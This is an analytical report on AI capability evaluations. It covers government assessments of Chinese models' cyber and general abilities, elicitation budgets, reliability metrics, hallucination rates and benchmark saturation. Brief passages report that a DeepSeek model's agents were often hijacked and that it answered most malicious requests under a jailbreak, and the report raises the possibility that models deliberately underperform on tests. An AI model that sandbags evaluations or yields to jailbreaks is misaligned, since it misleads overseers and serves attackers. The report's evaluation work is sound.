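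The estimates of China's lag, eight months in May and six in July, are not comparable, because by July CAISI had dropped the abstract-reasoning domain, where DeepSeek V4 Pro did badly, and added ExploitBench, which was not run on that model. The two Chinese models scored within about two points of each other on the seven benchmarks outside cybersecurity that were run on both. Much of the apparent progress from "similar to GPT-5" to "similar to GPT-5.2" must therefore come from the cybersecurity results or from changes to the scale.

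#### A faster and narrower verdict

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, published their joint result on 23 July, early enough for people to prepare for the weights' planned release. Working that quickly limited what they could cover. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers only cybersecurity, and the model's place on the scale comes from ExploitBench alone, so the institutes gave it a wider interval than the other models.

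Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the attacker can run any code on the target. The leading American models reached it on 20 of the 41 flaws.

The other test was The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. By the Wilson formula, its true success rate could be anywhere from 2% to 40%, so ten attempts are too few to tell how reliable it is. They do show that it can succeed, which is often more important for an attacker's tool. UK AISI and CAISI limited their conclusion to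 small, poorly defended networks that the attacker has already entered, because the simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score also differs between the two July publications. It is 21.4% in one and about 24.4% in the other, a difference of more than three times the standard error CAISI had reported. The institutes may have run the benchmark slightly differently the second time. Readers should compare models within one publication, not across several.

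These verdicts go out of date quickly. GLM-5.2 led open-weight models in cybersecurity for only a month before Kimi K3 overtook it. In August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 with further training (eWeek, *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, 2026). *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, published that analysis, but a test by the security firm Irregular is consistent with the finding. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an openly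 available model.

### Is one number enough?

A single scale assumes that models differ along one dimension, so that a model with a higher score is more likely to solve any task. The May results don't fit this assumption very well. Opus 4.6 is 199 points above DeepSeek V4 Pro, which implies that its odds of solving a given task are about three times as high. Since DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 74% on FrontierScience, Opus 4.6 should have scored well above 80%, but it scored 72%. DeepSeek V4 Pro was also ahead on all three mathematics tests, and its whole deficit came from hacking, software and abstract puzzles.

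"Eight months behind" is therefore misleading for an agency that wants help with scientific questions, and the individual rows of the table are a better guide than the overall verdict. Even cybersecurity involves more than one ability. In July, GPT-5.5 scored higher than Mythos Preview on the hacking puzzles (70.5% to 65.6%) but lower on ExploitBench (40.7% to 57.2%).

The doubts that Kearns and Wang raised apply here too: several abilities may describe models better than one, and item response theory may not suit language models at all. CAISI replies that it chose the one-parameter version because it is simple and predicts results well. This choice has some merit, since models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, and results from 35 models are not enough to estimate many separate abilities. CAISI has also begun to fit a separate scale for cybersecurity, which addresses part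 of the problem.

#### The lag depends on the test

The measured lag for the same model can vary with the type of task. UK AISI found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 on narrow cybersecurity tasks, but only to the older Opus 4.5 on its cyber ranges, simulated networks that take much longer to attack. It therefore reported a lag of four to seven months. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the same narrow tasks, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

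| Chinese model | Tests | Similar American model | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 2 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, narrow cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five domains | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, narrow cybersecurity tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
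| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, four domains | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | 7 months |

The Chinese models do worst on tasks that require long independent work or that the developer has not seen. Such tasks are closer to real use than short, familiar tests are, which is a reason to give the longer lags on these tasks more weight. An agency that will use a model only for short, routine questions has less reason to do so.

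#### An estimated score and some narrow intervals

DeepSeek V4 Pro's 32% score on the hacking puzzles is partly a prediction. CAISI ran the model on only some of the 285 puzzles. For the rest, it estimated the model's chance of success from the model's overall ability and the difficulty of each puzzle, which it judged from other models' results. This is a sensible way to save money if a single ability score is enough to predict results on hacking puzzles. If it isn't, the method may give a model too much or too little credit for hacking because of its results on other kinds of tasks. The 32% estimate appeared without a margin of error in both May and July.

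Some of the published standard errors also look too small. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME with a standard error of 0.8 points, which fits 207 right answers in 210 attempts, but the test has only 30 questions. CAISI seems to have run each question seven times and treated every attempt as a separate question, which understates the error, as the last section explained. If it did the same when fitting the single scale, the intervals on that scale are too narrow as well. This would hardly affect a gap of 460 points, but it could matter for the claim that two models are "similar".

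### A government judging its rivals' products

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and the administration has been open about the result it wanted. In CAISI's announcement of its first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that the weakness showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

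The benchmark scores support the first statement for the models tested at the time. They don't support the second, since a less capable model can still be safe to use. Other parts of the evaluation are more relevant to that statement. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow an attacker's instructions, and with a common jailbreak the model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. These figures are also specific to the models tested. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better, so they don't apply to foreign AI in general.

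Several aspects of the centre's evaluations might favour American models. The centre picks the benchmarks, and it has more experience with American models. In July it also tested the American models with their system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. This is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, because a refusal would otherwise count as a failure. But members of the public can't get the American models in that form, while anyone can run the Chinese ones without such filters. The difference in what an ordinary attacker can use is therefore smaller than the difference in the scores.

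Pre-commitment addresses part of this suspicion because it prevents CAISI from choosing benchmarks after seeing the results. CAISI could still choose benchmarks on which Chinese models were already known to be weak. Outsiders also have to trust that it chose the benchmarks in advance, and the suite changed between May and July. CAISI could easily settle the matter by publishing the list of benchmarks and their weights before a model comes out, with a reason for each change since the last assessment. It wouldn't need to reveal any of the tasks.

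The centre's treatment of the Chinese models is more reassuring. For mathematics it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and scores were 5–10% lower without it. It also published results that were awkward for the administration's message. In September 2025, one American model had cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance. In May 2026, CAISI reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks than GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price. Across the seven, DeepSeek's model ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This comparison covers only the tasks that both models solved, so it leaves out the money spent on failures.

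Independent results are the best answer to doubts about CAISI's impartiality, and some exist. On the narrow tasks in its own cybersecurity tests, UK AISI matched GLM-5.2 to the same American model as CAISI did. The institutes' work on Kimi K3 is weaker evidence of impartiality, because they did it together and both governments have reasons to worry about Chinese technology. Epoch AI, a research organisation outside government, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). Critics can also download the Chinese models and run most of the benchmarks themselves, but not PortBench, which is not public and accounts for much of the gap in software engineering (a later section compares it with SWE-bench Verified).

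#### The same gap in other units

Other public figures make the Chinese models look much closer. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the figure at around 3% by October. These figures don't necessarily contradict a lag of several months, because percentage gaps shrink when both sides approach the top of a test. CAISI's own table for May could support either view, since DeepSeek V4 Pro was three points behind GPT-5.5 on OTIS-AIME but 39 points behind on the hacking puzzles.

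American officials have not settled on one description of Chinese models. In November 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributed the models' spread in the American economy partly to their "near-frontier performance" and warned that they may differ from other models in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. Someone warning about competition can call a model that is a few months behind "near-frontier", while someone celebrating American leadership can describe the same model as "trailing far behind".

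Officials and journalists have also used the size of the gap to argue about its cause. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable, meaning that it trained its model on Fable's answers. The Decoder suggested that this might explain why Kimi K3 does well on general tests and poorly at hacking, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking questions and Moonshot would have had few such answers to copy. The explanation is plausible, but benchmark scores can't confirm it, because they would look the same if Moonshot had put less effort into training its model to hack.

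An official could safely summarize the May result by saying that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, a model eight months older, on a US government test suite covering five subjects, and that it was closer in science and mathematics than in hacking and software. Unlike "eight months behind", this wording lets a buyer or a security adviser see which part of the result applies to them.

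## How can an agency learn what a system cannot do reliably?

One success is enough to show that a system can do a task, provided it didn't cheat. A failure is harder to interpret, because the task may be beyond the system, or the evaluators may have written a poor prompt, set too small a budget or given up too soon. A failure is therefore weak evidence that a system cannot do a task unless the evaluators tried hard to get it to succeed.

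Suppose the hospital agency from the earlier example gives a model 40 attempts at turning one flaw in medical-records software into a working attack, and all 40 fail. If the attempts are independent, the true success rate could still be as high as 7% (the 95% upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts). At that rate, a criminal who tried 50 times would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once. The 7% limit applies only to attempts made in the same way, and a criminal may find a better method.

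### Bringing out what a model can do

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (2025) cites research in which elicitation improved results by about as much as using five to twenty times more computing power in training. Evaluators can elicit better results by working through the likely causes of failure one at a time.

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. In the GLM-5.2 assessment, CAISI used a mathematics prompt from Z.ai that asked only for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score, but scores were 5–10% lower without it. That drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst of the five models, which was under four points on each of the three tests.

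Next, evaluators can give the model tools, since a model that can only read a program may miss a flaw that it would find by running it. UK AISI also lists generating several answers and choosing the best, or having several copies of a model criticise each other's work.

A small token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. According to UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026), an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that would take a person a minute, millions for one that would take an hour and billions for one that would take a week. Evaluators can use this relationship to set a rough budget, although the institute has checked it only for software and hacking tasks. No model finished The Last Ones, the simulated network attack described earlier, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

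UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that when the institute raised its limit to 50 million tokens per attempt, models solved about 8% of the hacking tasks only after the budget passed 10 million. An attempt at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60, so the expense comes from running many tasks many times.

Larger token budgets help more in some subjects than in others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models on five benchmarks with 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. Scores kept rising well past the usual budgets on command-line tasks, expert knowledge questions and research-level mathematics, though the mathematics set had only 12 problems. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model levelled off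 within its usual budget. UK AISI suggests that extra computing helps most where an agent can check its own work, such as by running code. An agency testing a system's advice on benefit rules therefore probably has less to gain from a very large budget than one testing whether a system can hack.

A model's score also depends on how many attempts it gets and what it learns between them. McFadyen and colleagues let each model submit up to 999 answers. In one condition the model was told whether each answer was right, and in the other only that the answer had been saved. Repeated submissions improved scores on every benchmark, while feedback mattered most for expert knowledge and for one of the software benchmarks. The realistic condition depends on how the system will be used. An attacker can see whether a program has crashed, but a caseworker who gets five different answers about a client's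 eligibility has nobody to confirm which one is right.

Evaluators also have to separate refusals from failures, because both score zero. CAISI switched off the American models' external filters but left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models. It also did not test copies of GLM-5.2 with its trained refusals removed, though anyone with the weights can make such copies. This probably made little difference to GLM-5.2's hacking scores, since the model didn't refuse exploit-development tasks.

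Finally, the evaluators' own setup may cause a failure. UK AISI warned in October 2025 that bugs can stop an agent from solving a task, and that evaluators can't detect them from the pass rate alone. Its staff therefore read transcripts of the attempts. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its users. It checked the installation by reproducing two of the company's published scores.

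This effort can also produce a score that is too high. If evaluators try 50 prompts and report the best result, some of the gain is luck unless they run the final test on separate items, as recommended earlier. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also wants evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded. That record is particularly valuable for a negative result, because a sceptical reader can use it to see what the evaluators didn't try.

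### When have evaluators tried enough?

Evaluators can plot the score against the budget. If the score is still rising at the budget limit, it is only a minimum estimate of what the system can do. The research organisation METR (2026) suggests that a plain score is fine when extra spending barely changes it, but that the measure should include spending when the curve is steep.

On UK AISI's hacking tasks, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. In the institute's example, a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. At that rate, about 5.4 percentage points per doubling, evaluators would expect roughly 35% with 100 million, so they shouldn't report 30% as the model's limit.

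A flat curve is better evidence of a real limit, but it isn't conclusive. McFadyen and colleagues point out that a timeout, a cap on the number of steps or poor handling of long records can also flatten the curve. Evaluators should check how the failed attempts ended. If most of them hit a timeout, the flat curve reflects the timeout more than the model's ability.

Irregular proposes a stopping rule based on cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As an invented example, suppose evaluators make 100 attempts at each of three spending limits:

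| Spent per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 | $100 |
| $10 | 25 | $40 |
| $30 | 30 | $100 |

A buyer could reasonably stop at $10, where each success costs the least. A security agency should keep going, because a wealthy attacker might pay for the other five successes. UK AISI recommends relating the amount of elicitation to the attackers' skills and resources. This gives evaluators a defensible place to stop and limits their conclusion to attackers of that kind.

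UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* (2024) explains how to build a full argument from negative results. Evaluators list the ways the system could do harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. They choose test tasks that stand in for the easiest of these, and show that they tried hard to make the system succeed. If the system can't do harm in the easiest ways, it very probably can't do so in the harder ways either.

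The weak point is deciding what is easiest. NIST's work on GPQA showed that people's difficulty labels can be a poor guide to what is hard for models. UK AISI has also found that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, so models don't simply master easy tasks and then harder ones. Testing several of the easier routes to harm would be safer than relying on one. The template's developers add that confidence in the argument should fall as results approach the danger threshold, partly because a model might underperform on purpose, which a later section covers.

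### Measuring unreliability

Buyers usually already know that the system can do the task, and want to know how often it will fail when ordinary staff use it as they normally would. Testing with the best possible prompt and budget would give them the wrong answer unless they plan to use both at work.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adapts ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries to measure how reliably AI agents perform. The first version of the study covered 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. The conference version covers 15, including newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. The agents worked on GAIA, a set of 165 research tasks involving web browsing and files, and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 airline tasks because they contained errors.

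They used twelve metrics to measure four dimensions of reliability:

| Dimension | How they tested it | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times and compared the results, steps and costs | Results varied in all models; agents chose similar steps but in different orders |
| Robustness | Reworded instructions, caused tool faults and changed data formats | Faults and formats did little harm, but rewording hurt many models |
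| Predictability | Asked the agent for its confidence after each task | Average confidence became more accurate, but spotting individual failures improved on only one benchmark |
| Safety | Had a language model look for broken rules and rate the harm | Newer models broke fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation |

Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, but overall reliability, the average of the first three dimensions, improved only a little. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

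A model can be more reliable in some ways than in others. GPT-5.5 scored 0.95 and 0.97 out of 1 for robustness on the two benchmarks, but 0.61 and 0.84 for consistency, according to its *Agent* page on the study's online dashboard. A buyer who tested only whether the agent could cope with a broken tool would overestimate its reliability.

Two benchmarks with one scaffold each are a narrow basis for a claim about agents in general, and developers have released stronger models since. More encouragingly, McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models solve hard tasks more reliably when they have large budgets. This is compatible with the Princeton finding because they counted repeated successes on the same task, while the Princeton score also covers rewording, costs and confidence.

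Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability needs its own test because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. They accept that a model that is right 100% of the time is always consistent, but say current models are far from that on realistic tasks. Their argument is convincing for now, but it will weaken on any task where models approach a perfect score. An agency should use the study's method to test the system it intends to buy, since the published scores may not apply to that system.

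### Failures an agency can plan for

Two systems can each get 90% of decisions right but fail in different ways. One might fail on all claims from self-employed people, who make up 10% of claimants, and no others. The other might have a 10% chance of failing on each decision, whoever the claimant is.

Now suppose each claim needs five correct decisions. The first system handles 90% of claims without a mistake. The second gets all five decisions right on only about 59% of claims (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). It would have to be right about 98% of the time on each decision to handle 90% of claims correctly.

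The office can plan around the first system's failures by sending self-employed claimants to a caseworker. It can't do this with the second system, because nothing distinguishes the claims that system will get wrong. The office would have to check every claim, or run the system several times and take the majority answer. If the errors are independent, a majority of three runs is right about 97% of the time, at three times the cost. Repetition doesn't help if the system has already sent the wrong refund, and it doesn't tell the office which claims will fail.

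A predictable failure can still be unfair. If the office doesn't have enough caseworkers, self-employed people will wait longer than everyone else.

Rabanser and colleagues measure the difference between the two kinds of failure with this formula for the consistency of results:

consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the system succeeds at a task. A task scores 1 if the system always solves it or always fails it, 0.36 if the system solves it in four runs out of five, and 0.04 if it solves it in three. The first system's consistency is therefore 1, and the second's is 0.64. With only five runs per task, chance would raise the second system's measured score to about 0.71 on average. The researchers corrected a mistake in this calculation after an early version of the study, so agencies should quote consistency figures from the conference version.

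In their comment to NIST, the Princeton University researchers ask for evaluation reports to include how much results vary from run to run on each task. This takes almost no extra work if the evaluators have already repeated the tasks. The researchers also want claims to state whether a person will review the system's work. A system that is right 90% of the time may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it acts alone.

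#### Rare and serious mistakes

An accuracy score counts a badly formatted letter and a deleted database as equal failures. Rabanser and colleagues instead calculate a safety score by multiplying the chance of a violation by its average severity and subtracting the result from 1. They keep this score out of the overall average because good results elsewhere could hide a rare disaster.

The safety score can also hide how frequent and how serious a system's violations are. A system that commits minor violations (severity 0.25) in 10% of tasks scores 0.975, and so does one that commits the most serious kind (severity 1) in 2.5% of tasks. Most agencies would much prefer the first system. They should ask for frequency and severity as separate figures, which the researchers also report.

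Small benchmarks provide little reassurance that serious errors are rare. If a system makes none in five runs of 26 tasks (130 attempts), its true rate of serious errors could still be about 2%, or higher, because repeated runs of the same task tend to give similar results. To show with 95% confidence that serious errors occur in fewer than one case in 1,000, an agency would need about 3,000 independent cases without one.

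### How often does a model guess?

Random failures would be easier to manage if the system could flag them. This requires both calibration and discrimination, which people often confuse. A well-calibrated system is right about 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. A system with good discrimination reports higher confidence when it is right than when it is wrong. A system that gets 70% of cases right and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which cases a caseworker should check.

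Discrimination had generally improved in recent models, but it was poor on the airline tasks. For most models Rabanser and colleagues tested, setting aside low-confidence cases worked no better than setting aside cases at random. Only Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7 did modestly better. Before an agency builds a process in which the system decides when to call for help, it should test that decision on its own cases.

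For factual questions, Artificial Analysis publishes a simpler measure, the "hallucination rate" on its AA-Omniscience test. The test has 6,000 expert-level questions, and a model may decline to answer. The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, rather than declining or answering partly correctly, out of all those it fails to answer correctly. In spring 2026, the rate was 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 50% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 36% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 ran at different effort settings, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of 50 percentage points.

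The name is easy to misread. A rate of 86% means that a model guesses wrongly on 86% of the questions it doesn't answer correctly, not that 86% of its answers are wrong. Suppose a model with that rate answers 60% of an office's questions correctly. It then answers about 34% of all questions wrongly, which is 36% of the answers it gives. Another model answers only 50% correctly but has a rate of 36%, so it answers 18% of all questions wrongly, or about 26% of the answers it gives. The second model gives fewer correct answers but only about half as many wrong ones, which makes it safer for claimants who can't check what they read.

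A more capable model doesn't necessarily guess less. GPT-5.5 led leaderboards for coding and overall intelligence when it came out, although its guessing rate was the highest of the three. An office that accepted a model partly because it declines questions it can't answer should retest this after every upgrade.

### What a limitation statement should contain

A finding like "The model can't do casework" isn't useful because it leaves out which casework, under what conditions, and how hard anyone tried to get the model to do it. The table shows how two agencies might write more specific findings. All the details are invented.

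| Part | Benefits office | Hospital agency |
|---|---|---|
| Limitation | The chatbot miscalculates income for self-employed clients | The model did not turn any of 12 known flaws into a working attack |
| Conditions | Named model version; access to the state manual; questions in English | Named model version; standard scaffold; no internet; external filters off |
| Effort spent | Office's normal prompt and four rewordings, five runs each | 40 attempts per flaw with 50 million tokens each; prompts tuned on other flaws |
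| Failure types | Wrong on all 30 self-employed cases; wrong at random on 4% of others | 65% followed a wrong approach, 30% ran out of tokens, 5% refused |
| Severity | Clients may lose benefits; a caseworker can correct the error before a decision | One success could expose patients' records |
| Expiry | When the model, prompt or rules change, or after six months | After three months, or when a better scaffold appears |

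The benefits office can act on its statement immediately by keeping self-employed clients away from the chatbot. The hospital agency's statement is much weaker than its first row suggests. Almost a third of the attempts ran out of tokens, so the agency can't yet say the model is unable to attack the software. It should raise the token limit for those attempts and look into the refusals before it tells hospitals anything.

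Evaluators most often omit the part about effort. UK AISI notes that some organisations now report limits on tokens, steps, time and cost, but that the practice is inconsistent. If the limits aren't reported, a reader can't tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because the test allowed it too few resources.

### Do these statements go out of date too quickly?

A new model can make a limitation statement false, so an official might question whether the statement is worth writing. UK AISI reported in December 2025 that models could complete hour-long software tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% in late 2023. A rule written in late 2023 that assumed models couldn't complete such tasks would have become outdated.

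Fast progress is a reason to give each statement about a system's limits an expiry date, which evaluators can sometimes estimate. UK AISI measures the length of hacking task, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, it found that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If the best model manages two-hour tasks and an agency is worried about eight-hour ones, two doublings would take a little over nine months. With 50 million tokens, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper. If the doubling time shortened to match, the agency would have only about six months. The larger budget also raises the task length at the current frontier from roughly two hours to 14, so a statement based on the smaller budget that models cannot reliably complete eight-hour tasks may already be out of date when it is written.

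Statements about a fixed version of a model stay accurate longer, but they can still become outdated. Someone may build a better scaffold, and falling prices let more people afford large budgets. This risk matters most for models with published weights, because nobody can withdraw them. A benefits office that keeps the same model, prompt and rules faces less of this risk, but it still needs to monitor the system in use.

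The cases that the system failed are the part of the statement that will stay useful longest. The office can rerun them on each new version in an afternoon and lift the restriction on self-employed clients once the system passes reliably. It should also rerun a sample of the cases that the old version got right, since newer models do worse on some tasks and an upgrade may introduce new limitations.

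## What happens when the best models reach the top of the scale?

As models improve, they fail fewer of a benchmark's items, until the benchmark can no longer separate the best models. Specialists call this saturation. Some but not all of the tests in CAISI's July 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2 were saturated. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as an American model from December 2025, so the gaps below give a rough idea of how much recent progress each test can still measure.

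| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Best American model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 97.8% | 98.7% | 0.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 98.6% | 100% | 1.4 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 95.5% | 97.7% | 2.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 75.3% | 89.6% | 14.3 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3% | 70.5% | 31.2 |
| ExploitBench (working attacks) | 21.4% | 57.2% | 35.8 |
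| PortBench (software) | 41.7% | 80.1% | 38.4 |

The order of the models suggests that the best ones now score too close to the maximum for the mathematics tests to distinguish them, though Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.2 especially well in mathematics. Mythos Preview had the best score on five of the assessment's nine benchmarks but came last of the five models on SMT 2025. That test has 58 problems, so one problem is worth 1.7 points.

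### Why a nearly solved item adds little

Evaluators can also use the basic ability-and-difficulty model described earlier to measure how much information they lose as AI models near the top of the scale. If an AI model has probability p of solving an item, the item provides p(1 − p) units of information about the model's ability. Statisticians call this quantity Fisher information, and *Efficiency*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, explains how to use it to choose items. An item provides the most information at p = 0.5, where the value is 0.25. At p = 0.97, the value is 0.029, about 12% as much.

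The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the items' total contribution. Thirty items that a model solves half the time contribute a total of 7.5, which gives a standard error of about 63 points on CAISI's capability scale. Thirty items that it solves 97% of the time contribute 0.87, which gives a standard error of about 186 points. Evaluators would need about 258 of these easy items to match the precision of the first thirty.

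Percentage scores can obscure how little a test measures near the top of its scale. On a 30-item test, the standard error is about nine points at 50% but only three at 97%, so the error bars on a chart get shorter as the test becomes less useful. Near the top, a large gain in ability barely moves the score. An improvement that raises a model's score from 50% to 73% on one test would raise it from 97% to 99% on an easier one.

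### Why scores stop rising

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to tell apart statistically and are near the highest score the benchmark allows. If the scores are too close to tell apart but not near that maximum, the benchmark has stagnated, and better models or methods may spread the scores out again.

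High scores that have stopped rising may mean that models have mastered the task. They may also mean that part of the answer key is wrong, so even a perfect model would lose points, or that the test items have leaked and models have memorized the answers. The next section covers leaked items.

SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults, had both defects. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks from an older benchmark, kept 500, and published them in August 2024. By early 2026 progress had slowed, and the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports on a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers examined each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. Most often, the automatic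 checks rejected correct code, for example by requiring a function name that wasn't in the task description.

That makes about 82 flawed tasks. If nobody could solve any of them, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, yet Mythos Preview scored 89.6% in CAISI's table. A model may score above 84% because some of the flawed tasks are just difficult, because it guesses what the checks require, or because it has memorized the original repair. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, and that on one of them the model's reasoning drew on knowledge of the project's release notes. The last few points on this benchmark may reflect memorization more than skill. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and asked other developers to do the same.

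A weak test setup can also hold scores down. Epoch AI reports on its *SWE-bench Verified* page that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after it upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits. The page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Epoch had earlier estimated that 5–10% of the items were faulty, well below the share OpenAI's audit implies.

An agency can start to separate these causes by reading the items that all the leading models fail, because faulty items make up a larger share of the failures as models improve. Suppose the answer key is wrong for 25 of 500 items, and the best model fails all 25. Those items make up one-eighth of its failures if it fails 200 items in total, and half if it fails 50.

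A suspicious pattern in the scores can also prompt this check. On ARC-AGI-1, the oldest of three puzzle benchmarks from the ARC Prize foundation, ten entries in the results list score exactly 98.5%, and none scores higher. Either a few faulty puzzles or a few that are too hard for every current model would produce this pattern.

Even a valid high score may not show that a model has mastered the job. METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the software's maintainers would reject many of the solutions that pass the benchmark.

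### How long benchmarks last

Leading models went from failing almost all of ARC-AGI-3 to solving almost all of it in under six months. The benchmark puts a model into small games without instructions, so the model has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all the games, but leading models scored under 1% when ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 99.9% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% in November.

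Those two scores come from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It retains the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long records. On the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-6.2 Astra 70.3% on the standard setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Comparisons over time should use the same setup. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the standard setup in July, so the like-for-like rise by September was from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very fast.

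Whether ARC-AGI-3 is saturated therefore depends on what an agency wants to know. The adapted setup is closer to what an OpenAI customer would use, and the company's best models have saturated the benchmark under that setup. The standard setup tests all developers' models the same way, and scores on it can still improve.

Its predecessor, ARC-AGI-2, remained difficult for longer. ARC Prize reported a score of 37.6% for the best commercial model in December 2025, and by November 2026 the best score was 95.8%.

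ExploitBench may matter most to governments. Its scores varied widely across the models in CAISI's July table, but two months later a model had reached the maximum score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6%, December 2025 | 95.8%, November 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Under 1%, March 2026 | 70.3%, November 2026 |
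| ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | 99.9%, September 2026 | 100%, November 2026 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 74.9%, about August 2025 | 80.9%, February 2026 |
| ExploitBench, OpenAI's models | 78.5%, July 2026 | 100%, September 2026 |

#### How common is saturation?

Akhtar and colleagues measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks by comparing the best model's score with the fifth-best:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the gap

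saturation index = e^(−R²)

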